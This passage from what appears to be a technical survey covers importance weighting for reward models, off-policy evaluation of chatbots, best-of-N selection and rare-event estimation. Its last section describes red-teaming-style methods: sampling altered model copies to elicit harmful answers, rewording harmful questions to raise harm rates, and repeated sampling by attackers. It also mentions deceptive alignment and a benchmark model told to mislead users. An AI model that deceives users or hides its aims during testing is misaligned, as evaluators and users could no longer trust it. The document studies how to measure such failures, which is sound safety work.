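Three-stage OCRM beat every other method in all six settings. The gains were large for summaries and small for chatbot answers. Only the first column averages multiple runs (three), with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO, 2.9 for two-stage OCRM and 1.7 for three-stage OCRM. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate for summaries was 57.0% with PPO and 70.4% with three-stage OCRM.

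The whole procedure works well in these tests and adds little computation. For the smallest model, three stages took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO.

### How much of the gain comes from the weights

Ackermann and colleagues tested parts of the procedure separately on summaries, with one run each.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the optimiser and value network reset | 60.0% |
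| PPO with the KL penalty measured from a more recent policy | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 9 points that two-stage OCRM gained over PPO. The remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between runs.

In theory, with a KL penalty of β, the ideal policy is proportional to q · exp(r/β). If a second stage uses the same reward and measures the penalty from that policy, its ideal policy is proportional to q · exp(2r/β), as if β had been halved from the start. In practice the two are not equivalent. Ackermann and colleagues also ran ordinary PPO with five values of β from 0.05 down to 0.001, and none matched OCRM.

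They also tried larger powers for the weights, using two stages.

| Power | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 72.2% |
| Ordinary PPO | 64.4% |

There is no trend of greater improvement with more correction, though one might expect one, at least up to a point, if the weights were responsible for the improvement. The effect of retraining frequency is also evidence against the weights being responsible. In theory, retraining should be as frequent as possible, but retraining every 10,000 responses did worse than retraining every 100,000. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the value network is inaccurate for a while after each reset, and they may well be right.

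None of these runs retrained the reward model with equal weights. Retraining could help even then, because the policy has learned to exploit the old network's mistakes and a new network makes somewhat different ones. Until someone runs that comparison, the results support the staged procedure but not importance weighting.

The best evidence that the weights help comes from a toy problem in which each response is a point in a square. The reward model had only four hidden units, far too few to represent the true reward everywhere, and the starting policy covered the square broadly. With unflattened weights, OCRM came close to the best possible policy in three stages, while PPO stalled. Weighting should work under these conditions, but a language model's responses vary in far more than two dimensions.

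### Positive probability is not enough

Ackermann and colleagues point out that a language model with a softmax output gives every response a nonzero probability, so the starting model can in principle generate any response the new policy can. This satisfies the theorem's condition, but a finite dataset contains only the responses the starting model actually generated.

Suppose the starting model ends one summary in a thousand with a request for advice, and the trained policy ends nearly every summary that way. The reward model then has to compare policy summaries that both end with a request. Only one pair in a million from the starting model has a request in both summaries, so there is a 24% chance that 278,496 pairs include even one. About 556 of those pairs would have a request in just one summary. They can show whether people like the request, but they give much less evidence about which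 of two summaries with a request is better.

Ackermann and colleagues also prove a bound for exact weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, the corrected model's loss on the new policy's pairs exceeds the lowest loss its class can achieve by at most

4W · R + W · C · √(2 ln(2/δ)/n)

where W is the largest possible weight, C is the largest possible loss, n is the number of pairs, and R measures how well the class of reward models can fit random noise. With 100,000 pairs, a loss of at most 1 and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.09 for W = 10. For W = 1,000 it is 8.6, which guarantees nothing about a loss that can't exceed 1. Bringing it back to 0.09 would take a billion pairs.

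Two 106-token responses reach a weight of 1,000 if the new policy makes each token only 3.3% more likely. Flattening the weights keeps W near one, but the bound then applies to the flattened distribution instead of the new policy's responses. The bound's first term is also large when a network is large enough to fit random labels, because R is then large.

### A correct model needs no weights

Importance weights may be unnecessary even when they are exact. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) studies kernel ridge regression, a flexible form of curve fitting. As the data grow, the fitted function approaches the best approximation in its class, and the weights determine where that approximation has to be good. If the class contains the true function, the best approximation is the true function, so equal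 weights lead to the same answer as importance weights, provided that the source covers the target.

In their simulations, the training inputs were centred on 0 and the test inputs on 1.5. When the true function was smooth enough for the method to fit well, the unweighted fit was slightly better. When the true function was almost a step, which the method could only approximate, importance weighting reduced the error. Weighting also clearly improved a straight-line fit to the smooth function.

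*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proved a stronger result for models with a fixed number of parameters. If the model is correct, no method can beat ordinary unweighted fitting by more than a constant factor. The paper's examples include logistic regression, which is equivalent to training a Bradley–Terry reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features.

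Importance weighting can require far more data than an unweighted fit. Suppose a linear regression has 100 independent, normally distributed features, each with a standard deviation of one, and the average input moves a total distance of 10. By the formula of Ge and colleagues, the unweighted fit's error on the target doubles, so twice as much data makes up for the shift. The KL divergence is 50 nats, so an importance-weighted average would need roughly e⁵⁰ samples. The unweighted fit needs less data because a correct model can extrapolate to inputs it has rarely seen, while weighting can only emphasise samples that exist.

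Ge and colleagues prove that when the model is incorrect, unweighted fitting can give the wrong answer where weighted fitting finds the best one. Their guarantee for weighted fitting requires a limit on the largest weight.

Ackermann and colleagues assume that reward models are generally incorrect, which seems reasonable. A 1-billion-parameter network may not be able to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one exactly, and no single score can represent circular human preferences. But the size of the error matters, and Gogolashvili and colleagues argue that a larger model behaves more like a correct one because it can approximate the truth more closely. If its remaining error is small, weights can easily add more error through variance than they remove by reducing bias.

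### A network that fits everything ignores its weights

Importance weights affect a fitted model by setting which training mistakes matter most. If a network makes no mistakes on its training data, there are none to prioritize. Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested the effect of weighting in this case in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*

Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained an image classifier on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. By 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had almost disappeared. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%). Flipping 5% of the training labels made little difference, because the network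 could memorise the flipped labels too.

The explanation comes from earlier theory on linear networks. Once a network classifies every example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its scores. In a reward model, a pair's influence on the next update is its weight times 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. Suppose one pair has a gap of c and a weight of 1, and another has a gap of 2c and a weight of 256. Scaling up the scores increases c. When c is 1, the heavier pair has over 100 times as much influence as the lighter one. Their influence is equal at about c = 5.5, and at c = 10 the heavier pair has only about 1% as much. Eventually, the pairs with the smallest gaps determine the solution, almost regardless of their weights.

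Penalising large network parameters (L2 regularisation) restored some of the effect of importance weighting, because it limits how much the parameters can grow. Batch normalisation also restored some of it, for reasons Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain, but dropout did not. The strength of the correction therefore depends on a regularisation setting that has nothing to do with the two distributions. Removing examples from one class changed the predictions, and weighting the loss did not undo this.

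These experiments are limited evidence about reward models. The weights depended only on each example's class, not on how likely the example was under a target distribution. The weights' effect also faded slowly. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, the predictions of the most unevenly weighted versions took over 100 passes through the data to settle, when 3 or 4 are usual. A reward model that sees each comparison once or twice may finish training while the importance weights still affect its predictions.

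Later theory supports both the finding and this qualification. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain the fading formally through the solutions that gradient descent favours. But Kimura and Hino report that when training stops after a finite number of steps, weights can still affect generalisation by changing the gaps between classes and the balance between source and target.

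The gold model's labels always favored the response it scored higher, so they contained no random noise, and a large network could fit every training pair. Such a network could give nearly the same scores with or without the weights. That is harmless if its scores are also accurate for the new policy's responses, but ranking every training pair correctly doesn't guarantee this.

### Fresh comparisons

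The obvious alternative is to sample pairs from the current policy and ask people to compare them. Ackermann and colleagues reject this as costly and slow, and their experiments don't include it. The KL divergence roughly indicates how many fresh comparisons the old data could replace. Since a comparison has two responses, a typical new pair is about e^(2·KL) times rarer in the old data.

| KL divergence per response, in nats | Typical new pairs among 278,496 old ones |
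|---|---|
| 1 | about 38,000 |
| 2 | about 5,100 |
| 5 | about 13 |
| 10 | almost certainly none |

In the experiments on summaries, Ackermann and colleagues plot results at divergences of tens of nats and more. At such large divergences, a developer would learn more about the new policy's typical responses from even a few dozen fresh comparisons than from all the old ones with exact weights.

Human judgement matters as well as new responses. RLP-SPG samples ten responses to each prompt, groups them by meaning, and assumes that responses from the largest group are better than the rest. When Ackermann and colleagues tested it on summaries, it did worse than ordinary PPO, though they had to write their own version of the method.

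Before paying for labels, a developer can check whether the weights make a difference by training several reward models with them and several without, then comparing how the models rank the current policy's responses. If weighted and unweighted models disagree no more than two unweighted models trained with different random seeds, the weights have had no useful effect.

If the rankings do differ, finding out which are better requires fresh comparisons. A few hundred are enough to detect a large improvement, but a small one takes many more. If two reward models disagree on 15% of pairs, showing that one is a single percentage point more accurate takes about 6,000 comparisons. When that many are needed, it may be better to train on them than to use them to evaluate reweighting.

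Reweighting is easiest to justify when the policy has moved only a nat or two from the starting model, the developer knows that model's probabilities, and new labels are hard to get, perhaps because the original raters were specialists. Even then, the developer should confirm over several runs that the weighted reward model beats an equally weighted one on fresh comparisons, with the same stages and KL penalty for both.

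## Evaluating a new model from an old model's logs

A developer with a new chatbot often has logs of thousands of prompts, with the old model's responses and a rating for each response. Off-policy evaluation means using such logs to estimate how well the new model would do. Its standard methods assume that nobody can try out the new model. Landesberg and Narayan point out that developers usually can try out a new language model, because generating responses costs little and the main expense is grading them.

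There are three ways to get an estimate:

- Reweight the logged ratings. This needs no new responses, but it does need both models' probabilities, and the old model must cover what the new one writes.
- Generate new responses to the same prompts and have a cheap automatic judge score them, after calibrating the judge against a small number of trusted ratings. This needs no weights, but the calibration must also hold for the new model's responses.
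- Combine the two in a doubly robust estimate, which uses the weighted logs to correct the judge's scores.

### Longer responses and more turns

In a conversation, the weight is the product of the ratios for every token the model wrote. The probabilities of the users' replies cancel if users react to the same text in the same way, so five turns of 200 tokens are as hard to reweight as one response of 1,000 tokens. A rating given after the second turn needs only the ratios from the first two turns, so the same logs may be adequate for judging the start of conversations but not the end.

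Landesberg and Narayan simulated how response length affects the estimate, using exact weights and a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens. Except when the models differed least, the share of old responses that were typical of the new model fell from over 80% at 25 tokens to under 1% at 400. The weighted estimate's error grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5, while the error with fresh responses stayed near 0.01.

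The score in this simulation depended only on the first token, so weighting by that token's ratio alone would have worked at any length. The full weight failed because it also included the ratios of up to 399 later tokens, which had no effect on the score. With real ratings, nobody knows in advance which tokens affect the rating.

### A benchmark with five models

The main experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. The old model was Llama 3.3 70B. The four new models were an identical copy with a different random seed, the same model with a modified system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version told to confuse and mislead the user.

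GPT-5 scored every response, and Landesberg and Narayan treated its scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as the truth. The cheap judge was GPT-4.1 nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much. To calibrate it, they fitted a curve that never slopes downwards from its scores to GPT-5's. A second version of the calibration also used response length, because automatic judges often favour long answers.

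They ran 13 estimators 1,250 times each, with 500 to 5,000 prompts and GPT-5 scores for 5% to 100% of the responses. The table shows six of the estimators. The interval score is the average width of the 95% confidence interval plus a penalty when the interval misses the true value, so lower is better.

| Method | Pairs of models ordered correctly | Intervals containing the truth | Interval score |
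|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised weighting | 38.3% | 98.3% | 0.74 |
| Stabilised weighting | 47.1% | 99.1% | 0.57 |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78.3% | 99.2% | 0.22 |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights, using length | 94.1% | 99.3% | 0.14 |
| Fresh responses, uncalibrated judge | 90.9% | 0% | 2.96 |
| Fresh responses, calibrated judge, using length | 94.4% | 86.1% | 0.06 |

Self-normalised weighting did worse than chance, which would order half the pairs correctly. All the runs used the same 4,961 prompts, and the same few heavily weighted responses probably determined the order repeatedly.

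Fresh responses accounted for most of the improvement in ranking, since even the uncalibrated judge ordered 90.9% of pairs correctly with them. Calibration mattered more for the absolute values, because the uncalibrated judge's intervals never contained the true value. For the calibrated judge, refitting the calibration curve in every bootstrap sample and correcting the curve's average error raised the share of intervals containing the true value from 86% to about 95%. The doubly robust estimate did no better than fresh responses alone, because the weighted correction mostly added noise.

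Two features of the benchmark make the successful methods look better than they are. Four of the ten pairs include the deliberately unhelpful model, which should be easy to place last, and the ground truth comes from another language model's judgments.

### Why the ESS was misleading

Stabilising the weights raised the effective sample size (ESS) enormously and barely improved the ranking.

| New model | Raw ESS | Stabilised ESS | Old responses typical of the new model |
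|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Modified prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Unhelpful model | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

The method fits two step functions of the judge's score to the raw weights, one that never falls and one that never rises. It then averages these two functions and a constant weight of one, in the proportions that give the lowest variance. By default it also caps the variance of the weights at one, which guarantees an ESS of at least 50% for any data. A high ESS after these steps therefore shows only that the weighted sample is still close to the old model's sample, not that the logs cover the new model.

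Reweighting therefore can't produce the right answer for the unhelpful model. An ESS of 84.6% means the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.43. Reweighting can move an average by at most the standard deviation of the weights times that of the scores. Scores between 0 and 1 that average about 0.75, as the other models' did, have a standard deviation of at most 0.43. So the weighted estimate can't fall below about 0.57, but Landesberg and Narayan put the unhelpful model's corrected value at about 0.48.

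The confidence intervals were a much better warning than the ESS, which would have led an analyst to trust the ranking. Under stabilised weighting, the intervals contained the true value 99.1% of the time (excluding the unhelpful model), but they were far too wide to separate models with similar scores, which showed that the ranking was unusable.

### The identical-model test

The identical copy tests whether the probabilities are good enough to use. Its raw ESS should have been close to 100%, but it was 26%. If the errors in the log weights are normally distributed, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.2 nats, so a typical weight is wrong by a factor of about three. Landesberg and Narayan suspect a mixture of mismatched tokens, rounding and other variation between calls to the service that computed the probabilities. Stabilising raised the ESS to 99%, which hid the fault without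 repairing the probabilities. Landesberg and Narayan can't say how much of the failure on the other models came from bad probabilities and how much from poor coverage.

The test misses any error that affects both models equally, because such errors cancel when the models are the same. For example, Landesberg and Narayan ran all the models at a temperature of 0.7. They consider the scored probabilities exact because they sampled without discarding any tokens, but the probabilities are exact only if the scoring service also applied the temperature. If it did not, the copy would look no worse, but the weights for every other model would be wrong.

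### A lower limit on the error

Let T be a set of responses typical of the new model, with probability α under the new model and β under the old one. The old model's responses in T have an average weight of α/β. Since an average square is at least the square of the average, uneven weights can only increase the sum of squares:

Σ q(y) w(y)² over T = (α²/β) · (1 + χ²_T)

Here χ²_T is the chi-squared divergence between the two models' distributions within T. Now suppose that ratings of the same response to the same prompt vary randomly, with a standard deviation of at least σ. Each weight multiplies this noise, so the plain estimate from n responses has a standard error of at least

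σ · (α/√β) · √(1 + χ²_T) / √n

To measure β, Landesberg and Narayan calculate each response's average −log p per token under the new model. They find the value that 90% of the new model's own responses stay below, which makes α = 0.9. β is the share of old responses below the same value, and it appears in the last column of the ESS table. Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on logs when β is under 0.70.

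They describe the threshold as suited to detecting a difference of 0.02 with about 5,000 prompts, but they don't derive it, and the formula gives little support for it. The factor α/√β is 1.08 at a coverage of 0.70 and 2.06 at 0.19, the lowest coverage in the benchmark, so the minimum error only about doubles. Detecting a difference of 0.02 requires a standard error of about 0.005. With 5,000 prompts and a coverage of 0.70, that is possible only if σ√(1 + χ²_T) is below about 0.33, which can't be determined from the coverage figure. In the benchmark, any threshold between 0.50 and 0.79 would have given the same verdicts.

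Uneven weights inside T appear to matter more than poor coverage. Landesberg and Narayan report that the standard error was inflated 24 to 61 times for the three models that differed from the old one, and coverage accounts for a factor of at most about two. The model with the modified prompt had the best coverage of the three but the worst inflation.

The limit also has three weaknesses. If a program checks the answers, the same response always gets the same rating, so σ is zero and the formula allows a perfect estimate, even though the actual estimate may be very inaccurate. The proof assumes the true weights, so stabilised weights can give a standard error below the limit, though they add bias. Finally, T leaves out a tenth of what the new model writes. For the coding model that puts a security hole in one program in ten, coverage would be roughly 90% or higher, even though the old logs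 contain almost no insecure programs.

### Best-of-N selection

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N responses and a scoring function picks the one it rates highest. A larger N raises the score but can lower the true quality if the scoring function has flaws. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang et al., 2026) estimates the true quality for each N from logs with one rated response per prompt.

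The weight depends only on a response's rank. If a share F of the model's responses to the prompt score lower, and ties are negligible, the weight is N · F^(N−1). With N = 4, a response in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.5 and one at the top has a weight of 4. The analyst can estimate F from extra unrated samples, without knowing any probabilities. The weight never exceeds N, however long the response is.

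A large N still leaves a small effective sample size (ESS). The squared weight averaged over all ranks is N²/(2N − 1), so the ESS is roughly 2/N of the sample. For 3,973 prompts, the formula gives an ESS of about 930 at N = 8 and 31 at N = 256. Schweisthal and colleagues measured an ESS of about 25 at N = 256 and about 10 at N = 512 on school mathematics problems.

The experiments used three small language models with two scoring functions each. The table gives the ranges across these six combinations at N = 256, with the share of correct answers as the quantity to estimate.

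| Method | Width of 95% interval | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting alone | 0.63–0.74 | 92–95% |
| Doubly robust | 0.13–0.36 | 75–90% |
| Outcome model alone | 0.001–0.007 | 0% |

The intervals from weighting alone reflect the real uncertainty, but they are nearly useless because they cover most of the range from 0 to 1. The doubly robust intervals are too narrow, so interval width can also be misleading. This is likely because the error depends on a few heavily weighted responses where the outcome model is wrong, and many samples contain too few of these responses to show how much the correction varies. The outcome model alone had the smallest typical error in all six cases, but its intervals never contained the true value because they didn't account for the model's bias.

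These errors affect which N a developer would choose. With one language model and the weaker scoring function, the best choice was N = 1, and choosing the N with the highest doubly robust estimate lowered accuracy in 73% of runs. Schweisthal and colleagues instead recommend choosing the N with the highest lower confidence limit on its improvement over N = 1, and staying at N = 1 if no limit is above zero. With this rule, accuracy fell in 14% of runs, still more than the 5% the limits should allow. With weighting alone, the rule reduced the share of runs in which accuracy fell from 77% to 1%.

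The cautious rule misses some of the gain when a larger N really helps. With the better scoring function, the same model could gain 3.1 percentage points, but the cautious rule gained 2.2 with doubly robust estimates and only 0.4 with weighting alone.

### Treatment policies for sepsis

In medical records, weights deteriorate quickly over many decisions, even when each decision has few options. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the model proposes eight of 25 combinations of fluid and drug doses, and a separate value model picks one.

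Pei and colleagues evaluated this policy on the records of 500 patients, with about ten decisions each. If χ² were 0.5 per decision, ten decisions would divide the effective sample size by 58. The denominator of each weight, the probability that a doctor would choose a given treatment, is also uncertain. They had to estimate it from other patients' records, and errors in those estimates multiply from one decision to the next.

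On a scale where survival counts as 1 and death as −1, with a small discount for time, the doubly robust estimate was 0.881 for the new policy and 0.667 for the doctors. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.09 to 0.30. Several signs suggest that this interval is too optimistic:

- Pei and colleagues report a low ESS for every policy that departs from the estimated behaviour of the doctors.
- They limited each decision's ratio to between 1/20 and 20, and 47–48% of the ratios for policies of this kind hit a limit.
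- The same method gave impossible values for two other policies: −1.498 for random treatment and 1.022 for a version of the new policy without one of its filters.
- A value of 0.881 would mean that only a few percent of patients died, instead of the actual 15%.

Pei and colleagues are somewhat reassured by a second estimate, which uses no weights and also favours the new policy. But both estimates use the same fitted outcome models, so they can share errors. At a second hospital, the estimated difference was only 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. They say the policy needs a forward-looking trial before any clinical use.

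### Matching responses by meaning

When two models rarely write the same text, they may still write texts that mean nearly the same. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, use this to correct an automatic judge. They turn every prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. They then choose weights for the human-rated old responses that make them resemble the unrated new ones as closely as possible. The measure of resemblance is optimal transport, the least total distance needed to move one set of points onto the other. The estimate is

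(average judge score of the new responses) + Σ vᵢ · (human ratingᵢ − judge scoreᵢ)

where vᵢ is the weight of old response i and the weights add up to one. Since the method can choose the weights freely, the cheapest plan sends each new response to the nearest old one. In its basic form, vᵢ is therefore the share of new responses whose nearest rated neighbour is response i.

In a toy example with 1,000 rated and 2,000 unrated samples, almost all the ordinary density ratios were close to zero, so the doubly robust correction had little effect. The new method had the lowest error, and Xiang and colleagues report that it also outperformed the alternatives on real evaluation tasks.

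The method doesn't need overlap, but it assumes that the judge makes similar errors on neighbouring responses. It always finds a nearest old response, even if that response is unsuitable. If the new model writes insecure programs and the old logs contain only secure ones, an insecure program's nearest neighbour may be a secure program that differs by one line. The method would then apply the judge's error on secure code to insecure code, and the weights could still look even. Checking the distances would reveal new responses unlike anything in the logs, but it would miss this case because the two programs are so similar. The method also needs fresh responses from the new model, so it can't help an analyst who has only logs.

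### Where weighting works

Weighting works well when the models differ only in how often they choose each of a few options. Suppose an old assistant uses a search tool for 80% of requests, a calculator for 15% and a database for 5%, while a new one uses them for 50%, 30% and 20%. If the two assistants behave identically after choosing a tool, the probabilities of everything after that choice cancel, so the weights are 0.625 for search, 2 for the calculator and 4 for the database. The effective sample size (ESS) is then 58% of the sample, regardless of how long the responses are.

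Schweisthal and colleagues tested a small case of this kind with 24 possible actions and 4,096 logged outcomes. For N = 8, weighting alone was almost unbiased. Its 95% intervals were about 0.10 wide and contained the true value 94% of the time. A doubly robust estimate nearly halved the width without losing accuracy.

Landesberg and Narayan suggest that weighting may also work for short outputs and tool choices, though they did not test either on real models. In their simulation, weighted estimates were accurate at 25 tokens. When the models differed least, coverage stayed above 0.70 beyond 100 tokens. Weighting is easiest when the models are nearly identical, but the old model's unweighted average may then be just as good an estimate, so an analyst should check that weighting improves on it.

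### Choosing a method

If the developer can run the new model, its fresh responses are a better starting point than the old model's logs. In the benchmark, having GPT-5 score 5% of the responses was enough to order 99% of pairs correctly at the full sample size. This cost $4.05, while having GPT-5 score every response would have cost $55.

The judge still needs to be checked on the new model's responses. After calibration on the old model, it overrated the unhelpful model by 0.31. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o mini overrated its own pass rate by 0.065. Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting 50 to 200 trusted ratings for each new model to test whether the judge's average error is zero. If those errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, a check with 200 ratings can reliably detect an average error only if it is about 0.04 or more. Separating two models that differ by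 0.02 requires more ratings.

Fresh responses can't answer every question. They don't show whether users would have returned a month later, and a conversation needs someone to reply. An agent may also be too risky to run on real accounts. An analyst who has to rely on logs can proceed as follows:

1. Score the logged responses under the old model and an identical copy, using the same software and settings as for the real comparison. If the ESS is far below 100%, fix the probabilities before going further.
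2. Measure how many old responses are typical of the new model, and look at the raw ESS. Coverage below 0.70 is a good reason to stop, but coverage above it doesn't show that the logs include rare behaviour.
3. After any stabilising, multiply the standard deviation of the weights by that of the ratings. If the result is smaller than the difference that matters, the estimate can't detect that difference.
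4. Report the confidence interval and the old model's unweighted average beside the estimate, and treat impossible values for any of the models as a warning about all of them.

If the intervals are too wide to rank the models, collecting a few hundred rated responses from the new model will usually help more than refining the importance weights. If the new model isn't safe to deploy to real users, testers can often collect those responses in a restricted setting.

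## Estimating how often a model produces rare harmful outputs

A few hundred fresh responses can be enough to tell which of two models is better on average, but they provide almost no information about a failure that happens once in a million responses. Suppose a model answers some prompt harmfully with probability μ = 10⁻⁶. If we sample ten thousand responses, there is a 99% chance that none are harmful, in which case the estimated rate is zero. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million samples with no failures. Estimating the rate to within about 10% takes about 100/μ samples, or a hundred million.

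Rare failures still matter once a model has many users. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once per million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day.

Importance sampling can help because the analyst can choose the source distribution, which isn't possible when the only data are an old model's logs. The target p is the model under test, and the source q, also called the proposal, is a distribution that produces harmful outputs much more often.

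### Rare prompts and rare responses

A model's overall failure rate is an average over prompts, Σ D(x)μ(x), where D(x) is how often users send prompt x and μ(x) is the rate of harmful responses to it. An overall rate of one in a million could mean that one prompt in a million always produces harm. Repeating an ordinary prompt would then never reveal the problem, but anyone who learned the bad prompt could produce harm every time. The same rate could also mean that every prompt produces harm about once in a million tries, in which case an attacker could get a harmful response by sending any prompt enough times.

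Work on language models started with outputs that only rare prompts produce. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set up a deliberately simple task. They drew random prompts, let a small model pick its most probable next token, and estimated how often that token would be a particular rare one. According to ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, such estimates might help limit worst-case behaviour, including deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in testing but has other aims.

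Wu and Hilton compared two approaches. Importance sampling searches for prompts that trigger a given token, then reweights them to match the original prompt distribution. The other approach extrapolates from the model's internal activations on ordinary prompts. Importance sampling did best in their tests. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also measures rarity over prompts, but it works through a series of increasingly severe events and tracks the probability of each.

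The rest of this section is mostly about rare responses to a fixed prompt.

### The ideal proposal

Let h(y) be 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. The ideal proposal is the model's own distribution restricted to harmful responses:

q*(y) = p(y)h(y)/μ

Every harmful response then has a weight of p(y)/q*(y) = μ, so the plain estimate is exactly μ after a single draw. Nobody can do this in practice, because calculating the weight requires μ, the quantity being estimated. But the formula shows that a good proposal should make every harmful response more likely by the same factor.

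Self-normalising would make this estimate useless, because the ideal proposal draws only harmful responses and their weighted share is therefore 100% whatever the true rate is. The best proposal for a self-normalised estimate produces harmful responses only half the time. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, estimated the rate with and without self-normalising on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and found that the self-normalised estimate did worse.

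In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how close practical methods come to the ideal. They drew a billion responses from a small Qwen model, which gave them true samples of behaviours with probabilities down to 10⁻⁵, such as using a profane word. None of the methods they tested was accurate while using little compute. Methods that only changed the model's instructions or steered its activations hardly improved after about 100,000 model calls. Fine-tuning on true examples of the behaviour kept improving but needed about a million calls to match the other methods, mostly to find the examples.

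In one comparison, the KL divergence of the true examples from the sampler's examples was 3.1 nats for the fine-tuned model and at least 25.1 for a sampler that used selected instructions. By the exp(KL) rule for events, an accurate estimate would need roughly 22 examples from the fine-tuned model and roughly 80 billion or more from the other sampler. Ordinary sampling would need far fewer than 80 billion, even for a behaviour with a probability of 10⁻⁵.

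### An altered copy as the proposal

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by repeatedly asking five safety-trained models 313 harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without trying to bypass the models' safeguards. A fine-tuned language model scored each response on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and responses scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

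The table gives the share of questions that produced at least one harmful response. In the middle column, the model answered each question once and always picked its most probable next token.

| Model | One answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

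To estimate the rate for each question with less compute, Angell and colleagues sampled from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They then weighted the copy's responses to estimate the original model's rate. They chose the copy's settings with the cross-entropy method, which looks for the candidate closest to the ideal proposal distribution in KL divergence. They used a tenth of the questions to choose the same settings for all of them.

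With 500 to 1,000 samples per question, the results broadly matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples, 10 to 20 times as many. The method also needed fewer samples to estimate how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts.

Angell and colleagues plot their estimates against those from ordinary sampling and report that most agree, but they don't say how often the two disagree. They also leave out every question for which ordinary sampling found no harmful outputs. Ten thousand samples will contain no example of a one-in-10,000 failure 37% of the time, so the comparison is weakest for the rare failures that the method is meant to measure.

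Liu and colleagues, who developed a rival method, tested the method of Angell and colleagues on a 33-million-parameter story-writing model that continued one opening with a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. With 14,336 samples per run, the method estimated the rate as zero in 10.9% of runs. The estimates averaged 1.67 × 10⁻⁵, with a standard deviation of 3.72 × 10⁻⁵. For a true rate μ and the same number of samples n, ordinary sampling would have a standard deviation of √(μ/n), or 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, so by this measure sampling from the altered copy was no more precise. But it found toxic stories far more reliably, since ordinary sampling would estimate the rate as zero in 84% of runs.

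On Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 samples per run, the method's average estimate was 31% too low for disinformation, 44% too low for harassment and 129% too high for illegal goods. But the copy used as the proposal in this test produced disinformation in only 2.3% of its responses, compared with 2.6% for the original model. A proposal that doesn't raise the rate of harm can't reduce the number of samples needed, so these results probably understate how well the method can work.

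A good estimate for one prompt may still be a poor guide to the rate in deployment. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewording often changed the estimated rate by several orders of magnitude. One question's rate on Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%.

They then used these rates to predict the worst rate among n new prompts. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a rate of at most τ, the chance that at least one new prompt exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The predictions were accurate on the 70% of rewordings they had set aside. However, they split the rewordings at random, so almost every test prompt was a variant of a question already in the evaluation set, while users will also ask questions unlike any in that set.

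### Mixing the original model into the proposal

Angell and colleagues bring the altered copy closer to the original in two ways. At each token, they blend the two models' probabilities, with a share *a* coming from the original. They also switch to the original after a fixed number of tokens. They point out that any share above zero guarantees a finite KL divergence, but the variance can still be high.

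Mixing whole responses gives a much stronger guarantee. With probability a, the original model p writes the entire response. Otherwise the altered copy r writes all of it. The proposal is then

q(y) = a · p(y) + (1 − a) · r(y) ≥ a · p(y)

so no weight can exceed 1/a, however long the response is. The variance of a single draw's contribution is at most

Σ q(y)w(y)²h(y) = Σ p(y)w(y)h(y) ≤ μ/a

compared with about μ for ordinary sampling. With a = 0.1, the standard error can therefore be at most about 3.2 times that of ordinary sampling. To get this guarantee, the analyst must score every response under both models and use the full mixture as the denominator, whichever model wrote the response.

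When the models are blended token by token, each token's weight is at most 1/a, so the weight of a T-token response is limited only by (1/a)^T.

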